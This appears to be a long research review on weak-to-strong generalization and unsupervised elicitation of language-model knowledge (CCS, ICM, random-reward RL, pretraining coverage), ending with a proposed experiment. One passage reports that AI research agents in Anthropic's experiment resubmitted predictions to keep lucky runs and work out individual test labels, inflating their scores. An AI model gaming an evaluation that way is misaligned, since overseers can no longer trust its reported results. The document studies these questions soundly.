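Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other yes-or-no properties. For any such property of questions, $h$, with values 1 and 0, a probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has a loss of zero, because the two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The property could be whether a statement is true or whether the question has an even number of letters. Real probes can't express every property,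 so the proof doesn't show which one CCS will find. According to Farquhar and colleagues, that "depends on inductive biases", including the prompt, the model and the training method.

One test of the label-free methods used film reviews, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The methods had classified the original reviews well, but the added words reduced their accuracy to chance. Two simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

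The experiment with Alice can be read another way, because the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made Alice's opinion a good prediction of the next word as well. In a third experiment, the prompt gave only Alice's general attitude, which affected a topic-classification task when the text was about a company. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but nearly half of them learned Alice's attitude for companies and the rest didn't.

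The activations still contained the information about the reviews. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them, the reviews separated by sentiment, but less prominently than by Alice's opinion. So the model had the relevant knowledge, but the methods had no way to select it. A few weak labels could have selected it, as long as they didn't come from Alice. If the labels are right 70% of the time, a rule that follows the sentiment agrees with about 70% of them, and a rule that follows Alice's random opinion agrees with about half. Among 50 labelled reviews, the two rules disagree on about 25, and there is a 98% chance that most of the labels on those 25 match the sentiment rule.

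Later work tried to remove distracting features instead of adding labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and that the next most prominent may not be the difference between true and false. It therefore groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. This should help when a distracting feature splits the data into distinct groups, but it gives no general reason to expect the remaining direction to represent truth.

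### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger condition. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. It scores a set of labelled examples by

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other examples}\big)-C$$

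where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its label, $P$ the pretrained model's probability with the other labelled examples in its prompt, $C$ the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ a weight. Without the last term, giving every example the same label would often score well. The contradictions are simple ones, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so the method searches step by step:

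1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the current ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, replace the pair with the consistent combination that scores highest.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search continues.

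The search can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues then used the finished labels to train or prompt the model that produced them. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from other sources of labels, and with that of CCS. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics task and Llama 3.1 70B for the others.

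| Task | ICM | True labels | Labels from people | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog authors' gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – |

Five human annotators averaged only 60% on a sample of the blog-post test. The model did much better, which makes this a small example of a superhuman task. It didn't learn from people's labels, so it must have acquired the relevant patterns in pretraining. Those patterns came from text that people wrote, even though people are poor at recognising them.

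The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. A stronger reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels. The assistant trained with Claude's labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

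The reward models themselves differed more. With 5,000 examples each, the Claude Sonnet 4 reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The model therefore learned something from high-quality human labels that ICM couldn't extract from it.

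Another comparison tested whether the model was ignoring errors in its labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues randomly corrupted true labels until they were as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. This is the opposite of what happens with a weak supervisor, whose errors do more harm than random ones. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task. If so, even the wrong labels point to the rule the model will use, while random errors obscure it.

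ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. The model surely had a feature for the word "sun", but nothing in the prompt or the poems indicated that it mattered. Labels would have shown that it did, so a student can have all the knowledge a task needs and still depend on its supervisor to learn what the task is.

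*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes ICM and related methods as searches for answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model, which serves as the prior in Bayes' rule. The paper proves that this improves a model when the prior closely approximates the process that generated the real data. The theorem therefore attributes ICM's gains to prior knowledge. It also implies that if pretraining has made a common mistake more probable than the truth, the most coherent set of labels will contain the mistake.

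### Simpler methods and harder tests

Much simpler methods achieve most of what ICM does. Shrivastava and colleagues had a model label some examples, used those answers as examples in the next prompt, and repeated the process once, removing contradictions each time. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between asking directly and prompting with many true labels. When they fine-tuned the models instead, the method recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. They had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples.

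They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. The rule against contradictions required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their true labels matched, and different labels otherwise. Suppose four answers name four different cities and all are false. The rule requires all four to get the same label, so if one is obviously false, the method can label the other three false too. The method was therefore getting information from the true labels. This flaw is especially important because TruthfulQA is the only one of the four tasks built to separate the truth from what people commonly believe.

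The amount of data also mattered. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, true labels raised accuracy by about 10 more percentage points on GSM8K and Alpaca. Most label-free methods didn't improve at all, and the others improved much less than true labels did. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on this scale probably teaches the model something new, whereas a couple of thousand labels mostly bring out what it already knows.

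*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then tested several such methods, including CCS and the repeated-prompting method, on less convenient data. The repeated-prompting method needs much less compute than ICM.

In the first set of tests, the methods could track another feature instead of the truth. When a character in the prompt randomly agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because the model represents these features less prominently. With statements from a fact-checking website, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than truth, even when the question in the prompt was about truth.

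Another test used computer commands that were either safe or malicious. Most commands are safe in practice, so the researchers built a large unlabelled training set in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. They measured how often a method scored a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one; guessing would score 50%. None of the methods that used this training data exceeded 75%. A probe trained on a small number of true labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with the larger model.

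The last test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident only about the mathematics problems, but all the label-free methods were about equally confident about both. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find out what a model knows, because the scores don't show which questions the model can answer.

### Random rewards

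Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without useful supervision. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that this raised one model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced about three quarters of that gain.

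A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. But the effect depended on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Most of the gain also disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. *Checking the Checkers* describes three explanations but leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

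Shao and colleagues' explanation relies on clipping, a standard rule that limits how much one training step can change the probability of a response. With random rewards, updates in different directions should roughly cancel, but clipping can leave a small bias towards responses that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing something like computer code, which works well for it. Random rewards would then make it use this method more often, much as sharpening does.

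A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the pretraining data. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. Those answers would still be latent knowledge, but they wouldn't help with problems that nobody has solved.

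The third explanation is that the effect comes from the model's general strength. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. Some of the measured gain could also be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to format, and that one of the studies left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box.

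*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do. It proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness, then applies them to snapshots of a model from different points in its training. Early snapshots barely improved with either random or correct rewards. Later snapshots improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. With still later snapshots, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. The middle stage is the most relevant to weak labels, because the model has learned enough in pretraining to benefit from a good signal but still needs one.

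### What the automated researchers' methods used

In Anthropic's experiment, nine AI agents were free to try any source of improvement. Two people had reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences, and the agents' best method reached 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues don't explain how that method works, but they describe five others in detail.

| Method | What it uses besides the supervisor's answers | PGR |
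|---|---|---|
| CCS with random search | A direction in the student's activations, and the consistency of its answers | 0.93 |
| Label correction | The student's preferences before training | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Whether each label fits the student's internal features | 0.75 |
| Confident labels first | Nothing | 0.68 |
| Learnability | How much the student's loss on each label falls during training | 0.62 |

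The three most successful of these methods used what the pretrained student already represented. The first divides the work between student and supervisor in line with the knowledge account. It uses a CCS probe to find a direction in the student's activations. The probe can't determine which end of that direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agree. Finally, it makes random changes to the student's weights and favours those that make the student's answers confident and independent of the order of the two replies.

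The other two methods used much less existing knowledge and still did far better than the human-tuned ones. One trains first on labels the supervisor is sure about. The other gives less weight to labels the student has difficulty learning, on the principle that real patterns are easier to learn than errors. That principle is close to the inductive-bias account, but the result doesn't establish the account, because the student was pretrained and its knowledge may have made the correct labels easier to learn.

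The student's knowledge alone was also not enough. One of the methods the two people tuned, label-free elicitation based on the student's answers before training, also scored no higher than 0.23. The agents did much better by combining the student's information with the weak labels.

The methods transferred best to tasks where the student's prior knowledge was also good. The agents' second-best idea relied heavily on the student's answers before training. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, where those answers were much less accurate. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was unsuccessful. According to Anthropic's announcement, the researchers used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account, they used the label-correction method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. The model's initial preferences between replies were too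 weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too simply, by having the model choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to keep the random starts that happened to score best, or to work out individual test labels. The best method also succeeded on mathematics and code, which suggests that not all of its gain came from such tricks.

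### From a feature to a belief

These experiments leave little doubt that large pretrained models contain a lot of information about familiar tasks. They are weaker evidence that the models know the answers in the sense that matters for supervision. On most benchmarks, a feature for what is true and a feature for what an informed person would say give the same answers, so high accuracy can't distinguish them. The two features give different answers where people are wrong, and a probe or a set of coherent labels could follow the human answer there, as a human simulator would. The TruthfulQA result might have been evidence against this, but it depended on a rule that used the true labels.

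Burns, Ye and colleagues add that CCS can only work if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. Predicting text doesn't require checking every claim. The model may compute what a character believes, or what the next sentence is likely to be, without computing whether the statement is true. In that case there would be no hidden answer to find, even if the model could work it out when asked to reason.

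The results also show where weak labels might still matter. On the small datasets, label-free methods come so close to training on true labels that a high PGR is almost no evidence that a student learned from its supervisor. The 10 points gained only with 30,000 true labels are more informative, because no label-free method in those tests reached them. Training students on 30,000 weak labels from the same tasks would show whether flawed supervision can supply some of those points. If it can, the student has probably learned something from the labels, by averaging out their errors or by fitting the correct labels before the wrong ones. If the student does no better than the label-free methods, the supervisor has probably done little more than elicit what the student already knew.

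## Tests on tasks missing from pretraining

People have written at length about all the tasks on which label-free methods come close to training on true labels. Most weak-to-strong experiments also use familiar tasks, which Burns and colleagues list among the main weaknesses of their own work. They call this pretraining leakage. The pretraining data contained human work on many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, but there may be no such record of superhuman work.

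Burns and colleagues expect that future models could acquire superhuman abilities through self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning rather than imitation, and they suspect that such abilities would be harder to elicit. If so, existing results are too optimistic. Leakage also makes those results hard to interpret, because a student whose pretraining data covered a task might beat its supervisor through stored answers, useful features or a generic preference for simple rules. Removing the task from pretraining would separate these possibilities, but a task can be missing to different degrees. The data may lack its answers, its harder cases or everything related to it.

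### Photographs without class names

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment with photographs instead of text to avoid leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels and trains a network to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture. Burns and colleagues froze each network, fitted a linear probe to AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested the probe on 10,000 others.

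| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8, a vision transformer | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Stored answers can't explain these gains, because the students had never seen a class name and couldn't be prompted for one. The class names had to be learned from the weak labels, but there were only about 40 labels per class, and roughly 17 of those were wrong. A probe can learn 1,000 classes from so few labels, with so many errors, only if the features already separate most of the classes.

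The features probably did separate them, because DINO's developers trained it on photographs from the same collection. People chose those photographs to illustrate the 1,000 classes, and most show one main object. Learning to match crops of such pictures trains a network to tell objects apart. So pretraining lacked the answers but covered the inputs very well, and the experiment shows only that a student doesn't need the answers in pretraining. A better test of coverage would be to pretrain DINO on ImageNet without its many photographs of dogs, then check whether the student could still correct AlexNet's mistakes about breeds. A probe on the same network with random weights would show how much the architecture contributes by itself.

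### Chess puzzles harder than the labels

For chess, pretraining covered a closely related task. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. These games contain both good and bad moves, while solving a puzzle requires finding the best one. Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle as the list of moves that led to the position, so a model could answer by continuing the game. Larger models solved more puzzles this way without fine-tuning.

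Some large students with very weak supervisors failed to reach that baseline ability. PGR can hide this damage. Suppose a model solves 50% of puzzles before fine-tuning and 40% after training on weak labels, while its supervisor solves 20% and its ceiling is 80%. Its PGR is 0.33, which looks like a success, even though training on the weak labels lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

So coverage doesn't guarantee that a student will use what it knows. These students trained for five passes over 50,000 weak labels, without early stopping. Moniri and Hassani prove that something similar can happen in a simple network. Their student learns a hard feature in pretraining and an easy one from weak labels, which could not have taught it the hard one. It ends up with both, but too much training on the weak labels can make it forget the hard feature.

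In another experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions that were all correct, but only for puzzles that people find easy, with a maximum rating between 800 and 1300. Average accuracy over all puzzles improved, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, however, the models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

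Every label was correct, so copied errors can't explain the failure. Training on easy puzzles seems to have shifted the models towards moves that solve easy puzzles. Whatever they could do on hard puzzles came from pretraining. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because they reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to predict only the first move.

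Easy examples were more useful on the language tasks than in chess. Burns and colleagues defined a language example's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. Adding harder examples generally raised accuracy, but large models often did well after training only on easy ones. Better coverage of the language tasks in pretraining could explain this difference. But the language tasks were also yes-or-no questions, a much simpler kind of problem than choosing a move.

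### Adding coverage instead of removing it

Reward modelling provides the opposite test, because extra training on the text of the chatbot replies added coverage of the task's inputs without adding labels. This training raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and the gain also appeared when the supervisors received the same training. This is the most direct evidence in the 2023 experiments that coverage of a task's inputs helps, since the weak labels still came from models of the same sizes on the same comparisons. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, which would remove any influence of replies from people or stronger models and show whether familiarity with the inputs is enough.

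Yao and colleagues trained students from hundreds of pretraining snapshots, which varied in the amount of pretraining but not its content. A student's performance correlated more strongly with how accurately a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the snapshot's activations than with how well the snapshot predicted text. For one of the two models on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. This suggests that having a feature for the particular task matters more than general ability. But the students were also linear layers on a frozen network, so some of that correlation follows from the setup.

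The simulation by Yao and colleagues comes closer to removing a task from pretraining. The target depends on one direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining gives the student a starting direction. They varied the angle between the two. At 90°, where pretraining contained nothing relevant, the student stayed as far from the target as a random guess. This failure was inevitable because they had chosen such a hard target. The student could beat its supervisor when the angle was small enough, up to about 50° in their tests.

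### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Research on reinforcement learning has looked at coverage much more closely. Unlike the experiments with random rewards, the studies below reward only correct answers, so they show what pretraining has to contain for later training to work, but not how a student handles flawed labels.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the original model solves a problem once in 128 attempts, training that makes it succeed every time has arguably added no new ability. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning usually only makes existing abilities more reliable. Their trained models did better on a single attempt, but the advantage shrank as the number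 of attempts grew.

Several 2026 results agree:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning.
- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 256 attempts at each problem in five sets of mathematics problems. After standard reinforcement learning, it solved 5.4% of problems that it couldn't solve before, but it no longer solved another 6.3%.
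- *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern on factual questions. Trained models were well ahead with few attempts, but the gap narrowed towards 256, which suggests that training made known facts easier to recall and added few new ones.
- According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Wang and colleagues recovered much of the gain without training, by starting the model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright".

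However, pass@k can overstate what a model knows. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 23% chance of getting the right one within 256 attempts. The tests also cover school and competition mathematics, which are common in pretraining data. Other researchers report substantial gains on artificial tasks that are rare in pretraining data. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained models to combine functions in ways the original model couldn't.

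### Corpora with known gaps

It is hard to be sure that a task is missing from a web-sized corpus, because nobody can list everything in it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating the entire corpus. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem has a known number of steps and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counts as correct only if every step is right, so a correct final answer reached by guessing doesn't count.

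In one experiment, pretraining covered problems of two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on these problems but didn't raise pass@128, whichever problems they practised on. When they practised on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what pretraining had covered, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 steps. Practice on problems far too hard for the models didn't help. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that both sides of the dispute are right about the tasks they tested, because reinforcement learning adds most at the edge of what a model can already do.

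A second experiment varied how often a setting appeared in pretraining. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 steps in one setting, but only the simplest, two-step problems in the other. The models then practised on both settings.

| Share of the second setting in pretraining | Result of reinforcement learning in that setting |
|---|---|
| None | No transfer |
| 0.1% | No transfer |
| 1% or more | Success on problems of up to 20 steps |

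The models therefore needed to have seen the basic parts of the second setting, but not its hard problems. With enough exposure, their solutions to harder problems also had structures unlike those they had learned in the first setting, so they were doing more than copying old solutions and changing the nouns.

The failure at 0.1% may partly reflect the amount of practice, although it looks like a fixed minimum. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a small puzzle game. Usually, a key opens a chest four times out of five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Under the rules they tested, switching to the hammer is the better choice after two failures with the key. They generated nine million games for pretraining and controlled how often the player switched after those two failures.

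When the corpus showed the switch in one of every 23 such decisions, 21 of 30 training runs learned it. When the switch appeared in one of every 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because using the key kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times as much practice at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

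The explanation is a matter of counting. The training method compares attempts at the same problem in groups, and it learns to use the hammer only from groups in which at least one attempt uses it and wins. If each attempt does so with probability $p$, then $G$ groups of $N$ attempts contain on average

$$G\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

successful groups. In these experiments, 10 expected successful groups gave a run about a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine in ten. With $p$ at one in 10,000, a run with 25,000 groups of four expects about 10, so it will probably fail, while a run four times as long will probably succeed. If $p$ is zero, no amount of practice helps.

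Success on some rules was also enough to teach a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one case, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for a rule on which the model had never tried the other tool during training.

These results probably exaggerate how much a student with weak labels depends on coverage. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes, but a label can supply an answer that the student would never have produced. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher's guidance on a small number of problems near the limit of the model's ability gave the model some successes to learn from, and pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Weak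 labels could provide the same help when they are correct, but a wrong label can teach a mistake that a correct reward would never have strengthened.

### The missing experiment

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have removed one task from a student's pretraining data and left the rest unchanged. The theory has a similar gap. Awano and Suzuki's theorem, for instance, applies only to covered tasks.

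The experiment would vary whether pretraining covered the task and whether the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. Generated corpora would make it practical.

1. Generate two corpora that are identical except that one contains the task. Fill the gap in the other with an equal amount of unrelated material, then pretrain the same architecture on each.
2. Make two sets of weak labels with 30% errors. In one, scatter the errors at random. In the other, let them follow a rule simpler than the task itself, such as getting every problem that mentions a giraffe wrong. Give each question the same label every time, so that students can't average repeated answers.
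3. Train both models on both sets of labels, and measure each student against its own ceiling and its own score before fine-tuning.

If only one of the explanations were true, the results should look like this:

| Did pretraining cover the task? | Errors in the weak labels | If gains come from knowledge | If gains come from generic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Scattered | Large gain | Large gain |
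| Yes | Follow a simple rule | Gain, if the student's own answer wins out over the rule | Little or no gain |
| No | Scattered | No gain | Large gain |
| No | Follow a simple rule | No gain | Little or no gain |

Some of these results are predictable from existing work. Networks trained from scratch have learned to recognize digits from mostly wrong labels, and Abreu and colleagues' students learned invented facts from unreliable supervisors. In both cases, the errors were scattered, pretraining hadn't covered the task, and the gains were large. Prior knowledge therefore can't be the only explanation of weak-to-strong generalization. It also doesn't always prevent a student from learning a simple pattern of errors. When Burns and colleagues put the errors on the longest questions, their students learned those errors quickly even though the tasks were familiar.

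The most useful addition would be a third set of labels, from a real small model trained on the task. As in most weak-to-strong experiments, its errors would be neither random nor as simple as the giraffe rule. If knowledge explains the usual gain, the gain should mostly disappear when the task is missing from pretraining. If generic bias explains it, students pretrained with and without the task should gain about as much, provided the small model's errors are slower to learn than the truth. An intermediate result would show how much each contributes. For example, a PGR of 0.6 with coverage and 0.2 without it would mean that coverage accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

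As in any test that removes pretraining, a student whose pretraining lacked the task must still be able to learn it from true labels. Its ceiling may still be lower than that of a student pretrained on the task, which can raise its PGR even when its accuracy is poor. The results should therefore include accuracy as well as PGR.

The number of bits a student learns from its labels would provide a second measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define one to help distinguish elicitation from teaching. Take each training label in turn and record the student's loss on it before training on it. Add up these losses over $n$ labels, then subtract what the finished student would lose on $n$ new ones:

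$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on label $i$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained student's average loss on new labels, both in bits. The result is roughly how much information from the labels helps the student predict new ones. Labels unrelated to the inputs give a value near zero.

With 30% scattered errors, a student that has learned nothing about the task has a loss of 1 bit per label, and one that has learned it perfectly still has a loss of 0.88. Suppose a student whose pretraining covered the task needs 100 labels to go from 1 bit to 0.88, with nearly all the improvement at the end. It has absorbed about 12 bits, enough to select one of a few thousand things it had already learned. If a student whose pretraining did not cover the task improves steadily between the same losses over 50,000 labels, it has absorbed about 3,000 bits,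 so it must have learned a great deal from the labels. Both students could start and finish with the same accuracy. The measure is harder to interpret when the errors follow a pattern, because learning the pattern also improves the student's predictions of new weak labels and so adds to the bits absorbed.

The experiment should also remove the task from the pretraining corpus in stages, since Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models could solve 20-step problems in a setting where they had seen only two-step ones. One version of the corpus could leave out the answers, another the harder problems, and a third everything in that setting. If a student keeps its advantage over its supervisor until the two-step problems are removed, it needs to learn the parts of the task in pretraining but can learn to combine them from the supervisor's flawed labels.

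## What each account predicts for superhuman tasks that pretraining did not cover

An experiment that removes a task from pretraining in stages must measure how much of the task the model still has, and research on coverage offers a way to do that. This research also helps with superhuman tasks, because pretraining can fail to cover a task in several ways, and the two explanations of weak-to-strong generalization make different predictions for each.

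### Coverage as a probability

Let $c$ be the probability that a pretrained model gives to the correct answers to a question. Someone who samples answers from the model needs about $1/c$ of them to find a correct one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect this probability to the pretraining data. They write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ in the data and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ for its probability under the model, and define the coverage profile as

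$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the data's answers whose probability in the data is at least $N$ times their probability under the model, so lower is better. If a solution has probability 10% in the data and 0.1% under the model, the ratio is 100, and the solution counts toward the share for any $N$ up to 100.

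Chen and colleagues prove that a low profile is both necessary and sufficient for success at best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest on the task. Suppose 10% of the answers in the data are correct and the model neglects 1% of all the answers. The neglected answers might all be correct, so the error could be as high as 10%.

Their theory assumes that the data already contain good answers. If the data don't, they see "little hope" that learning to predict text will produce a model that covers the task. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better coverage. On a graph-reasoning task, their model's fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse.

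Learning from weak labels requires less of the model than learning by sampling does. On a yes-or-no task, the model can easily produce either answer, so learning depends on the probability of the true rule after pretraining, written earlier as $P(f \mid D)$. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, each label carries at most 0.119 bits, so picking out a rule with probability $c$ takes at least about $\log_2(1/c)/0.119$ labels.

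| Probability of the true rule after pretraining | Guesses needed to find it by sampling rules | Minimum number of weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 84 |
| 1 in a million | about a million | 168 |
| 1 in $2^{7700}$ | about $10^{2318}$ | 65,000 |

The last row is the earlier example of a linear rule over 10,000 features. Sampling would never find that rule, but a large dataset of weak labels might be enough to teach it. The table's numbers are minimums, since training can fail to find a rule even when the labels contain enough information to identify it.

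### Skills learned from outcomes

A model can acquire an ability that no human text demonstrates. The AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions. Pretraining data can't have contained the counterexample, because nobody knew it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

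Nobody needs weak labels for an answer like that, because anyone can check it. Supervision is difficult when people can't check the answers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that overseeing smarter systems is hard because there is no way to obtain the true answers.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a new ability in a model under controlled conditions. They took the mechanics of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots, and turned them into puzzles in a programming language they invented. A four-billion-parameter model failed every test puzzle of one type, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help because no attempt earned a reward.

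Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions slightly, but it stayed below 1%. After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate changed little for about 450 training steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

Coverage after pretraining was therefore close to zero, but by the end of reinforcement learning the model had mastered the task. A supervisor who arrived then would have been giving weak labels to a model that already knew how to do it, so the knowledge account predicts a large gain from few labels here too.

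That prediction holds only if the model represents what the supervisor is asking about, which may differ from what it was rewarded for. A model that learns to write programs that pass tests has to represent what the tests check. Training puts less pressure on it to represent whether the program does what the user wanted in situations the tests leave out. The model could therefore be superhuman at writing code and still have no latent answer when a reviewer asks about those situations.

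*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes signs that it treats as strong evidence of knowledge, though it doesn't define knowledge. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact, and that this tracking lowers the model's loss. To check for this sign, one should ask whether the fact ever affected the model's success in training.

Scrambled labels would probably be less informative on these tasks than on familiar ones, where a model can often work out what to do from the instructions and example questions. A student could know the relevant concept and still score at chance with scrambled labels if the concept has no ordinary name, as happened with the poems about the sun. If the concept does have an ordinary name, the prompt may lead the student to draw on what people usually write about it and give a competent human answer instead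 of its own.

Under the inductive bias account, a student can outperform its supervisor without already having skill at the task, but only if the supervisor's errors are harder to learn than the truth. This gain usually requires many more labels.

### Tasks built from covered parts

Pretraining may cover every step of a task without covering the whole task. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem 12% of the time. If the probability per step is 0.5, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, even though every step is familiar.

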